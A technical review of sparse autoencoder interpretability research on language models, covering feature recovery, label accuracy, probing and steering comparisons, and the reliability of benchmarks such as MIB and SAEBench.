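Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic activations, where they knew the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, combined about 20 of them at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, each of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which trains a series of nested dictionaries) recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

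Making all the features equally common helped only TopK, which then recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, where a feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity was above 0.8. Reconstruction accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

The 7% to 9% figure is not an estimate for language models, because the synthetic features were independent of one another and unusually crowded. About 20 were active in 100 dimensions, compared with about 7 per 100 in the Gemma SAEs above (160 features in 2,304 dimensions). TopK again recovered features best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, but this advantage did not carry over to real activations, where the frozen baselines came about as close to matching TopK as they did to matching the other designs.

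### Uses that need a unique dictionary and uses that do not

None of the SAEs in these studies produced a canonical set of features. The features in a dictionary depended on its seed, and changing its size both added features and recombined existing ones. This undermines an ambitious hope, cited by Paulo and Belrose, that researchers might list every feature in a model and so check, for example, that it will never lie. The absence of a lying feature from one dictionary is poor evidence that the model has none, since a larger dictionary or one trained with another seed might contain it.

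Finding a feature for a practical task, such as detecting lies, does not require a unique description of the activations. Paulo and Belrose, and Leask and colleagues, favour this pragmatic view of SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues criticise the methods used to evaluate SAEs, not SAEs in general. Determining whether SAE features perform such tasks better than simpler methods requires testing both on those tasks.

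Claims about what a model represents need more evidence than claims that a feature is useful. A researcher who claims that a model represents lying along a particular direction should show that the direction recurs across seeds, preferably with the data in a different order, and that intervening on it has the expected effects. If only the surrounding subspace recurs, the evidence supports a claim about that subspace, but not a claim about any particular direction within it.

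## SAE features on new data and practical tasks

The best-known SAE features come from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) presented features for the Golden Gate Bridge, transport infrastructure, errors in code, flattery and awareness of gender bias. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images.

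The researchers also used the features to steer Claude. Claude normally advised walking when asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. When the researchers fixed the transport feature at five times its maximum activation, Claude advised walking across the bridge. Anthropic later offered the public a chatbot that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in its replies.

These demonstrations used chosen features, and the study's measurements covered less than the demonstrations did. It graded how well activating passages fitted a feature's label, on a four-level scale from irrelevant to a clean match. It also compared two ways of predicting how much a feature influences the output. Attribution, an estimate that takes little compute, agreed with the effects of ablation much better than the strength of the feature's activation did. This is a concern for automatic labels because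 they depend only on activations.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained SAEs only on the residual stream in the middle of the model. They thought that even their largest dictionary, with about 34 million features, was orders of magnitude short of a complete set. Larger dictionaries also contained a larger share of dead features, which never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. The researchers also looked for features that represent the intermediate steps of an inference. When Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, features for Bryant, Los Angeles and California were active, but the researchers found only a few examples this clear.

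### The same experiments on Llama 3.1

Outsiders cannot check these results directly because Claude's weights are private. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) therefore repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with 32,768 features for each of its 32 layers.

The basic results replicated. A coffee feature in layer 18 activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and activated more strongly the more closely a sentence related to coffee. Strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Suppressing it removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. Features for regret, lists and conditional phrases such as "would have" also matched their labels, both in what activated them and in how they affected the output.

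Other features did not:

| Topic in the feature's label | What Ronge and colleagues observed |
|---|---|
| Coffee (layer 29) | Also activates on "coffin"; suppressing it made the model write "casket" |
| Morocco | Also activates on "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Also activates on exposure in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Ignores "coffee" on its own but activates after "cup of", even in "cup of poison" |
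| Climate change | Activates on about 97% of all tokens |

Similar labels were also a poor guide to how features differed. Layer 18 had five coffee features, with labels that mentioned, for example, café culture or coffee's cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten terms for each label. Only two of the five lists activated the matching feature more than the other four features.

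The evidence that steering is fragile is weaker. Slightly strengthening a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the model named tennis only at twice that strength. But each result is one 70-token continuation sampled with one seed, and any small disturbance might change a sampled answer from one popular sport to another. Steering by the same amount in random directions would show how often that happens.

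Features also needed very different steering strengths, from 2 for the coffee feature to 15 for the one that produced lists. The units may explain some of this difference. Templeton and colleagues expressed strength as a multiple of a feature's maximum activation, whereas Ronge and colleagues used a multiplier on the feature's direction, which does not account for how strongly the feature normally activates.

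The replication cannot show whether Claude's features have the same faults. Anthropic's largest dictionary was about a thousand times larger than those for Llama, and larger dictionaries make finer distinctions. For example, a single San Francisco feature in Anthropic's smallest SAE corresponded to eleven in its largest. The coffin example also comes from a late layer, while Anthropic studied a middle one. The Morocco and exposure features, however, come from layer 18.

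Ronge and colleagues looked for failures among a few dozen features, much as Anthropic had selected successes, so neither study can be used to estimate what share of features fit their labels. The replication does establish that features that fit their labels occur alongside features that don't, and that the label alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

### How a feature for the letter S can miss "short"

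The coffee feature in layer 29 activates too broadly. A feature can also fail to activate on words that its label plainly covers, and training for sparsity can cause this. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) called this effect feature absorption.

Suppose the activation for the word "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for words that start with S and one for "short" itself. An SAE can represent it in two ways:

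| Features in the dictionary | Active on "short" | Strengths | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S", and "short" alone | Both | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| "Starts with S", and "short" combined with "starts with S" | Only the second | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are exact, but training favours the second because it uses fewer features and has a smaller penalty. The "short" feature has absorbed the information about the first letter. The "starts with S" feature still activates on other words that start with S, and anyone who looked at its strongest examples would label it correctly. But if it were used to detect words that start with S, it would miss "short" without any warning.

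### Features that seem to detect reasoning

Another problem is that a feature that seems to detect a complex behaviour may only detect a simple verbal cue that usually accompanies it. Several studies have searched for "reasoning features" by comparing a model's written reasoning with ordinary text and selecting the features whose activations differ most. But written reasoning contains many words such as "wait" and "therefore". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features detect the reasoning or the words.

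They first show why an SAE might prefer the words. Suppose that an activation has a strength of 1 along a direction for "wait" and a strength of 0.1 along each of 100 other directions, which together represent the content of the reasoning. The two parts have the same length, because $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1^2} = 1$. If all the directions are perpendicular and the penalty on total strength has weight $\lambda$, the best code for a coordinate of size $x$ is

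$$z = \max(x - \lambda/2,\ 0)$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8 and all 100 other coordinates fall to zero. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this result for content that varies randomly across many directions. The proof applies to an idealized SAE and doesn't establish how often this happens in practice, so they ran experiments.

For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the researchers picked the 100 features that best separated reasoning from web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into 64-token web passages, for instance by putting three at the start or scattering them throughout. If a feature responds to reasoning itself, three stray words should have little effect on it.

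Across 22 combinations, these insertions activated between 45% and 90% of the selected features. That range includes small effects, and Ma and colleagues classified each feature by the most successful of eight ways of inserting words, which raises the percentages. In the 14 main combinations, between 23% and 66% of features showed a large effect. Still, the insertions could raise activation nearly as much as real reasoning did. In Gemma-3-12B-Instruct at layer 22, for example, they raised the features' average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on reasoning text.

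Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to try to show that a sample of the remaining features did not detect reasoning. Gemini guessed what each feature detects, then wrote texts without reasoning that should activate it and reworded reasoning passages so that they would no longer activate it. A text without reasoning counted only if it reached half of the feature's maximum activation on reasoning, and a reworded passage counted only if it stayed below 5%. One feature, for example, activated on travel advice that began "To reach the ancient temple ruins, tourists first need to", but not on a plan for answering a question that Gemini had rewritten without "first" and "need to".

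None of the 248 features passed. This result is less conclusive than it looks because the test had no positive control. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and it might have found them for almost any feature, including the well-behaved coffee feature in Llama. Some counterexamples are also debatable. For example, one is advice on crossing a mountain pass safely, which involves planning, and many people would count that as reasoning.

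The selected features also depended heavily on the dataset. When Ma and colleagues compared the top 100 features from a set of mathematics problems with the top 100 from a set of general questions, only 11 to 32 appeared in both lists. A feature for reasoning in general should appear in both.

The paper describes the effect of steering with three of the features as minimal, but it reports that accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. These drops don't show that the features carry out reasoning, since strong steering in an unrelated direction could also impair the model. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by such comparisons, so a model's reasoning might still be spread over many features.

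### One concept in five datasets

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked at a concept that takes different forms in different settings: whether a model can answer a question with the information it has. They searched SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2, for features that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a dataset of short passages with questions about them. For comparison, they trained ordinary linear probes on the same activations. They then tested both on four other datasets:

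| Dataset | Why some questions are unanswerable |
|---|---|
| IDK | The passage lacks the answer, as in SQuAD |
| BoolQ | The passage does not settle a yes-or-no question |
| Equations | One of the variables has no value |
| Celebrities | The question asks the age of an invented person |

On SQuAD, the best SAE features were correct about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%. Neither was reliable on the other datasets. In layer 31, several features and the probe did well on the equations, and a few features matched the probe on IDK. Some features also did well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly, but the features did badly on BoolQ. Heindrich and colleagues report that, overall, the features ranged from almost random to better than the probes. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on new data.

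Rewording the prompt's instructions made little difference, so the features did not depend on one exact template. The probes' accuracy on new datasets, however, depended strongly on which SQuAD questions they were trained on. A comparison using a single training sample could therefore have favoured either method.

When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a feature with over 80% accuracy every time. They take this as evidence that good features exist and that the usual search fails to find them. But a dictionary of 131,000 features may well contain one that detects undefined variables and another that recognizes famous names without containing any for answerability, which would also explain the result. The linear probes had trouble too, which suggests that Gemma may not represent these cases as one concept. If so, the failure to transfer is partly due to the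 researchers' choice of concept.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Researchers rarely know which concepts a model uses, so they usually cannot check whether an SAE has found them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues proposed a practical test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). If SAE features correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should outperform one that uses raw activations, especially when labelled examples are few or unreliable.

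The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet expresses happiness. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks, all applied directly to Gemma-2-9B's activations. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

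With so many methods, an SAE probe could easily win by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose methods as a practitioner might, by taking the one with the best validation score and then using it on test data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. When corrupted or shifted data made this way of choosing unrealistic, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

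| Condition | Range tested | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly worse on average; chosen for 14 of 113 tasks |
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 | No average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
| Changed test data | Eight tasks with translated or altered text | Often worse than logistic regression |

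An SAE probe can fail on translated text. In one task, a feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. Llama's coffee feature worked in three languages, so whether an SAE feature works across languages evidently depends on the feature.

Anthropic researchers earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues trace a similar advantage in their own experiments to a weak baseline. When the SAE and baseline probes both read only the last token of a text, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6%. This fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also read the whole text. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), a post about the paper,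 Kantamneni and colleagues call their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

The study does not cover every way to build an SAE probe. Probes with more features did better, and Kantamneni and colleagues mention a study by Gallifant and colleagues (2025) in which SAE probes that used all the features beat the baselines on safety-related tasks. However, those baselines used only one token, the weakness just described. Among eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

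Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a safety problem in March 2025, which led them to give SAE research a lower priority. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards), and they tested their probes on jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. They had expected a probe built on a few SAE features to be less easily misled by accidental patterns, but it did worse than an ordinary linear probe. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* reports that the ordinary probes performed almost perfectly and needed little compute. Such a strong baseline left the SAE probes almost no room to do better. This is less of a problem for the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, which included some that the researchers expected to be hard.

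### Steering with SAE features

Probes only read activations, but in *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) also tested whether SAE features are useful for changing what a model writes. They took 500 concepts from SAE feature labels at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. A language model then wrote texts with and without each concept, which gave the supervised methods 144 training examples per concept.

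To test steering, the researchers gave Gemma ordinary instructions and tried to make it bring the concept into its answer. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + 1/s_3}$$

with a score of 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the user's question would have an ordinary average of 1.33 but scores 0. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the rest, which avoids the problem of giving every feature the same dose.

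Asking the model to mention the concept worked best, followed by finetuning, which means training the model further on examples. SAEs did worse than both. They also did worse than the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it and uses the result as the steering direction. The difference in means was also better than SAEs at detecting concepts.

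The supervised methods had labelled examples that the SAEs did not use, but this does little to excuse the SAEs' results, because the training data for a concept cost under one cent, at less than $0.00006 per generated example. A stronger objection is that AxBench tests the SAE and its labels together. If the label on a feature is wrong, steering with that feature will fail to produce the labelled concept even if the feature represents something else well.

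Later work suggests that the labels and the choice of features accounted for much of the gap. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label SAE features. On AxBench, these features performed almost as well as LoRA, a common form of finetuning that trains only a small number of added weights, so the dictionaries contained useful steering directions that the original evaluation missed. But the procedure relies on supervision, and much of the appeal of SAEs is that they find features without it. Prompting also ranked above finetuning in the original AxBench results, so SAEs that nearly match LoRA would still rank below prompting.

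### Whether SAEs are better at finding unknown concepts

All these tests start with a concept the researcher has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains the poor results. An SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activation, so using it should not help a probe that has enough data, and prompting should work well on a model trained to follow instructions. But researchers cannot use a probe or a prompt to look for a concept nobody has thought of, whereas an SAE gives them a long list of candidates to search.

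The position paper's best evidence comes from a study by Movva and colleagues (2025), with which it shares a lead author. The researchers wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines and how the two parties' speeches in the US Congress differ. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, picked the features that best predicted clicks or party, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. This method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, counting phrases, using topic models or skipping the SAE, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

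That is a fair comparison against several alternatives. Once the researchers have a hypothesis, they can also test it without the SAE by relabeling the headlines and checking whether the topic predicts clicks. A feature that misses half of the relevant headlines would make a poor detector, but it can still suggest a true hypothesis, so absorption and bad labels matter less here.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether SAE features are the units of a model's own computation. It studied headlines, and a dictionary with arbitrary features could be just as useful if it suggested hypotheses that survived testing.

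The second piece of evidence does concern a model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a close relative of SAEs to study how a language model writes rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and for words with that rhyme were active before the model began the next line, which suggested that it plans the rhyme in advance. Interventions supported this, which makes the finding much stronger than if it rested on feature labels alone. The method also didn't require anyone to guess "rabbit" beforehand. But Peng and colleagues report no comparison with another method on the same question, so the example shows that such features can lead to a discovery, but not that they do so better than other methods.

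Peng and colleagues also mention studies that used SAEs to find unexpected differences between models, such as a larger model's better use of archaic spellings, and surprising human preferences in training data, including a preference for some toxic answers. Like the headline hypotheses, these findings are useful leads because other researchers can check them directly.

The division between known and unknown concepts is less clear than the argument requires. Two of the experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues were attempts at discovery. In one, which used a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, an SAE feature for punctuation revealed an accidental difference that nobody had specified: ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and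 found that it also responded most to punctuation.

The other dataset, CoLA, contains sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single SAE feature disagreed with many of the labels, and on inspection many of those sentences seemed to be mislabelled. Logistic regression again found such errors. When three language models voted on the correct labels, the two methods were about equally accurate across all the sentences, but the SAE feature did better on those mislabelled in CoLA. This difference is not good evidence of an advantage for SAEs. With only two possible labels, a classifier is right on the mislabelled sentences exactly when it disagrees with CoLA, so even random guessing would score 50% on them.

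Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE can offer more than a single probe, because it splits the difference between two sets of texts into many features, while a probe gives one direction that may mix several causes. This is the most plausible advantage of SAEs for discovery. Neither of their two examples tested it, since each had one main flaw to find. A better test would be to plant several independent flaws in a dataset and count how many of the flaws researchers find with an SAE, with probes, and with a language model that reads the texts.

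## Benchmarks: what the scores measure and how noisy they are

When researchers plant flaws in a dataset, they know the correct answers, but nobody knows which features or circuits a language model really uses. Designers of interpretability benchmarks can therefore build artificial systems whose mechanisms they know, or score real models on proxies, which are measurable properties that a correct explanation ought to have. The artificial systems may not resemble language models, and the proxies may not track what researchers want to know.

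### Planting the answer

Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the transformer's circuit exactly. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that these transformers are unrealistic test subjects because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no features in superposition.

Gupta and colleagues instead trained networks to contain a chosen circuit. During training, they applied interchange interventions to the network and to the program it was meant to implement, and penalized any difference between the outputs. They also patched the parts of the network outside the intended circuit and penalized any effect on the output, because those parts could otherwise contribute to the computation. InterpBench contains 86 such networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit.

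Although their weights look much like those of ordinary networks, these networks are very small and each performs a single task. Even their ground truth depends on the ablation method, because parts outside the planted circuit affect the output under zero ablation but not under mean ablation.

The way the circuits were planted may also favour some discovery methods. ACDC, which patches connections one after another and discards those with little effect, did best on 16 of the networks, and EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it. Plain EAP, which relies on gradients, did badly. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in these networks were very small, perhaps because they had trained the networks until every intervention gave the right output. EAP's low rank may therefore partly reflect the training procedure.

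*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests SAEs on synthetic activations, which are generated as sums of known feature directions without training a network. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Most of the features are arranged in trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as something can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, on the assumption that SAEs for language models also have fewer features than the models themselves.

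The benchmark treats each SAE feature as a detector for the planted feature it matches best. It reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the detector's activations that are correct) and recall (the share of the planted feature's activations that it detects). Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1 among the SAEs, about 0.88, although they reconstructed activations poorly. Logistic regression probes trained on labelled activations averaged 0.97.

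Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each from the activation before choosing the next, reconstructed activations best but recovered the planted features poorly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, reconstruction improved further and recovery got worse, because these SAEs were exploiting accidental overlaps between directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test because an SAE that fails on synthetic data, where every feature is a direction by construction, is unlikely to succeed on a language model. This assumes that the synthetic data are easier in every respect. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly those features are correlated, and some of the benchmark's results depend on such settings. For example, when the strength of activations varied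 more, ordinary SAEs with a sparsity penalty matched the planted directions best. The benchmark does show that SAEs can fail even when features are linear, so their failures on language models are not evidence that the models' features are non-linear.

### The two tracks of MIB

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) mostly scores methods on real models. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. MIB includes a model in a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly.

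In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's connections by importance. The benchmark keeps between 0.1% and 50% of them, in nine steps, and patches the rest with activations from a counterfactual prompt. If $m$ is the logit difference, a circuit's faithfulness is

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

The benchmark plots $f$ against circuit size and calculates two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If a method's circuits have $f = 1$ at every size, it gets a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. Another method's circuits might have $f = 1.5$ at every size because they leave out components that work against the right answer. That method gets a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5, so it scores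 better on CPR but worse on CMD. CMD is the better measure for explaining what the full model does.

The other track uses interchange interventions to test whether a method can find a variable of an algorithm inside an activation. It adds RAVEL, a set of prompts about the country, continent and language of cities. If a method copies only the country from Tokyo to Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say people there speak French. Copying the whole activation would change both answers, so RAVEL penalizes methods that copy too much.

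DAS scored highest on this track in the original results, and SAE features did no better than neurons. For the continent variable in Gemma, interventions had the expected effect 75% of the time with DAS, 66% with selected neurons and 64% with selected SAE features.

### How the ranking changes with the model and task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest published comparison on MIB, a competition with ten methods from four teams. In the circuit track, Nikankin and colleagues had the strongest CMD scores. They discarded connections whose effect changed sign between bootstrap samples. Mondorf and colleagues averaged four discovery methods and had the strongest CPR scores. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths through the model instead of single connections.

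These are some of the CMD scores, where lower is better:

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Llama, IOI | Llama, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Brunello and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | – |

All four methods have excellent, nearly equal scores on GPT-2, but this doesn't hold for other models. On the same task, the path method's score on Qwen is close to random. The filtering method does well on IOI in every model but scores worse than plain EAP on the multiple-choice questions with Llama. That dataset has only 110 training questions, but the small sample can't fully explain the result, because the same method scored 0.08 and 0.07 on it with Qwen and Gemma.

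Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner, because the best method depends on the metric. A method can also use different circuits for each metric. Mondorf and colleagues' combined method scored a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2. No single set of circuits could achieve both, because circuits with an average faithfulness of 2.43 differ from the full model's faithfulness of 1 by at least 1.43 on average. Scores also depend on which activations a method patches in while it ranks the connections. With EAP on IOI in GPT-2, counterfactual activations gave a better CMD (0.03) than average activations (0.29). On an InterpBench network with a planted circuit, average activations did slightly better, scoring 0.78 against 0.73, where higher is better and a random ranking scored 0.44. *MIB* acknowledges that the metric and the counterfactual prompts are part of what defines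 a task.

In the variable track, two non-linear extensions of DAS raised RAVEL scores in Llama from 75% to about 84% for continents and from 58% to 70% for countries. These gains are hard to interpret because Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently complex map can find any algorithm in almost any network. Arad and colleagues cite this result and ask for controls to test whether the new methods found the variable in the model or learned it themselves. It is mildly reassuring that the simpler extension, which has no extra network layer, did about as well as the more complex one, but this does not replace such a control.

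### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled the standard set of tests for SAEs:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Core metrics | How accurately the SAE reconstructs activations and preserves the model's predictions |
| Sparse probing | How well a probe on a few SAE features detects a concept, over 5 datasets |
| Sae-probes (added later) | The same, over the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues |
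| Autointerp | How well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a written description |
| RAVEL | Whether editing features changes one attribute of an entity and leaves others alone |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Whether disabling features removes a bias from a probe |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Whether disabling features harms the probe for one class more than the probes for others |
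| Unlearning | Whether disabling features removes chosen knowledge from a chat model |
| Absorption | How often a specific feature takes over the work of a general one |

To measure SCR, researchers might, for example, train a probe to recognize doctors on data in which every doctor is male, so the probe partly learns gender. They then disable the $N$ features most associated with gender and measure how much of the accuracy lost to this bias returns on balanced data. For TPP, they might train one probe for each of four professions and disable the $N$ features that matter most to one of them. If accuracy falls by 20 percentage points for that profession and by an average of 5 for the others, the score is 0.15.

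None of these metrics compares SAE features with the model's true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), by a SAEBench contributor, examines whether six of them are good substitutes for that comparison. It leaves out absorption, which diagnoses one specific fault, and unlearning, which requires chat models.

### Scoring the same SAE five times

Chanin first ran each test five times on one SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, changing only the evaluation seed. Any difference between the scores is therefore noise.

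| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL (disentangle) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

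The minimum reliable difference is the gap that two SAEs need, with one run each, before a researcher can be 95% confident that the gap is more than evaluation noise. If $s$ is the standard deviation, it is

$$\Delta_{\min} = t \times s\sqrt{2} = 2.776 \times 1.414 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The factor $t$ would be 1.96 if we knew the standard deviation exactly, but it is larger because five runs give only a rough estimate of it.

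Suppose SAE A scores 0.74 on sparse probing with one feature and SAE B scores 0.72. The standard deviation $s$ is 0.009, so the minimum reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.009 = 0.035, and the gap of 0.02 is too small to say which SAE is better. If five runs on each SAE average 0.74 and 0.72, the minimum falls to $2.306 \times s\sqrt{2/5}$, or about 1.46 × 0.009 = 0.013, and the gap is reliable. (Chanin gives the multiplier for five runs as roughly 1.0, which does not fit his own formula.) On sae-probes, a gap of 0.02 would have been reliable with one run. On TPP with 50 features, an SAE would have to score almost twice the average in the table for the difference to be reliable.

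An average score can have a small standard deviation even when its components fluctuate more. RAVEL's disentangle score is the average of two other scores, one for changing the chosen attribute (0.676, standard deviation 0.019) and one for leaving the other attributes alone (0.736, standard deviation 0.018). The average has a standard deviation of only 0.001, so the fluctuations must almost cancel, which means that runs that change the chosen attribute more often also disturb the others more.

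A repeatable score may still measure only part of an SAE. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of another Gemma Scope SAE, so that each feature activated on the usual inputs but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Such an SAE is useless for steering or editing. Its scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp barely changed, because those tests use only the encoder. Its RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and its TPP and SCR scores fell to about zero.

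### SAEs of known quality

For the second part of the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data and built versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR for planted features. He then checked whether SAEs that matched the planted directions more closely also scored higher. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a metric orders the SAEs perfectly, and 0 would mean that it gives no information about their order.

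Sparse probing did fairly well, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.87 when the probe could use 16 features and the SAEs had enough capacity for the planted features in question. However, its simplest tasks were too easy to identify the best SAEs. Nearly every SAE scored above 99% on them, although the SAEs' average match with the planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

SCR's correlation with SAE quality was 0.65 with 10 features disabled and −0.64 with 500 disabled, so better SAEs tended to score worse at the larger setting. Even with 10 disabled, 11 of the 35 SAEs scored higher than a perfect one that Chanin had built from the planted features. This is a serious fault in a metric, regardless of any assumption about language models.

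The synthetic evidence against TPP is more mixed. With 10 features, TPP's correlation with quality was about zero, but when Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the synthetic data, the correlations were between 0.65 and 0.77. Each of those tests included only five trained SAEs, along with the perfect SAE and three deliberately damaged ones, which are easy to rank. Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation among trained SAEs was 0.90 on one variant and −0.10 on another. Two unrelated rankings of five SAEs typically have a correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5, so this difference is weaker evidence than he suggests.

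### Scores that fall during training

In the third part, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, autointerp and RAVEL's disentangle score all improved over that time. TPP fell in all four SAEs with 50 or more features disabled. SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs even at its standard setting of 10 features. In one of them, it fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 between the 100-million-token mark and the end of training, which is three times the minimum reliable difference.

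Training could make an SAE worse in one respect and better in others, so a score that falls during training does not necessarily mean the metric is broken. This defence is weak for SCR, because its score also fell as SAE quality rose on the synthetic data, at least when it disabled many features. For TPP, the decline during training is the main evidence of a problem. Chanin recommends using neither metric.

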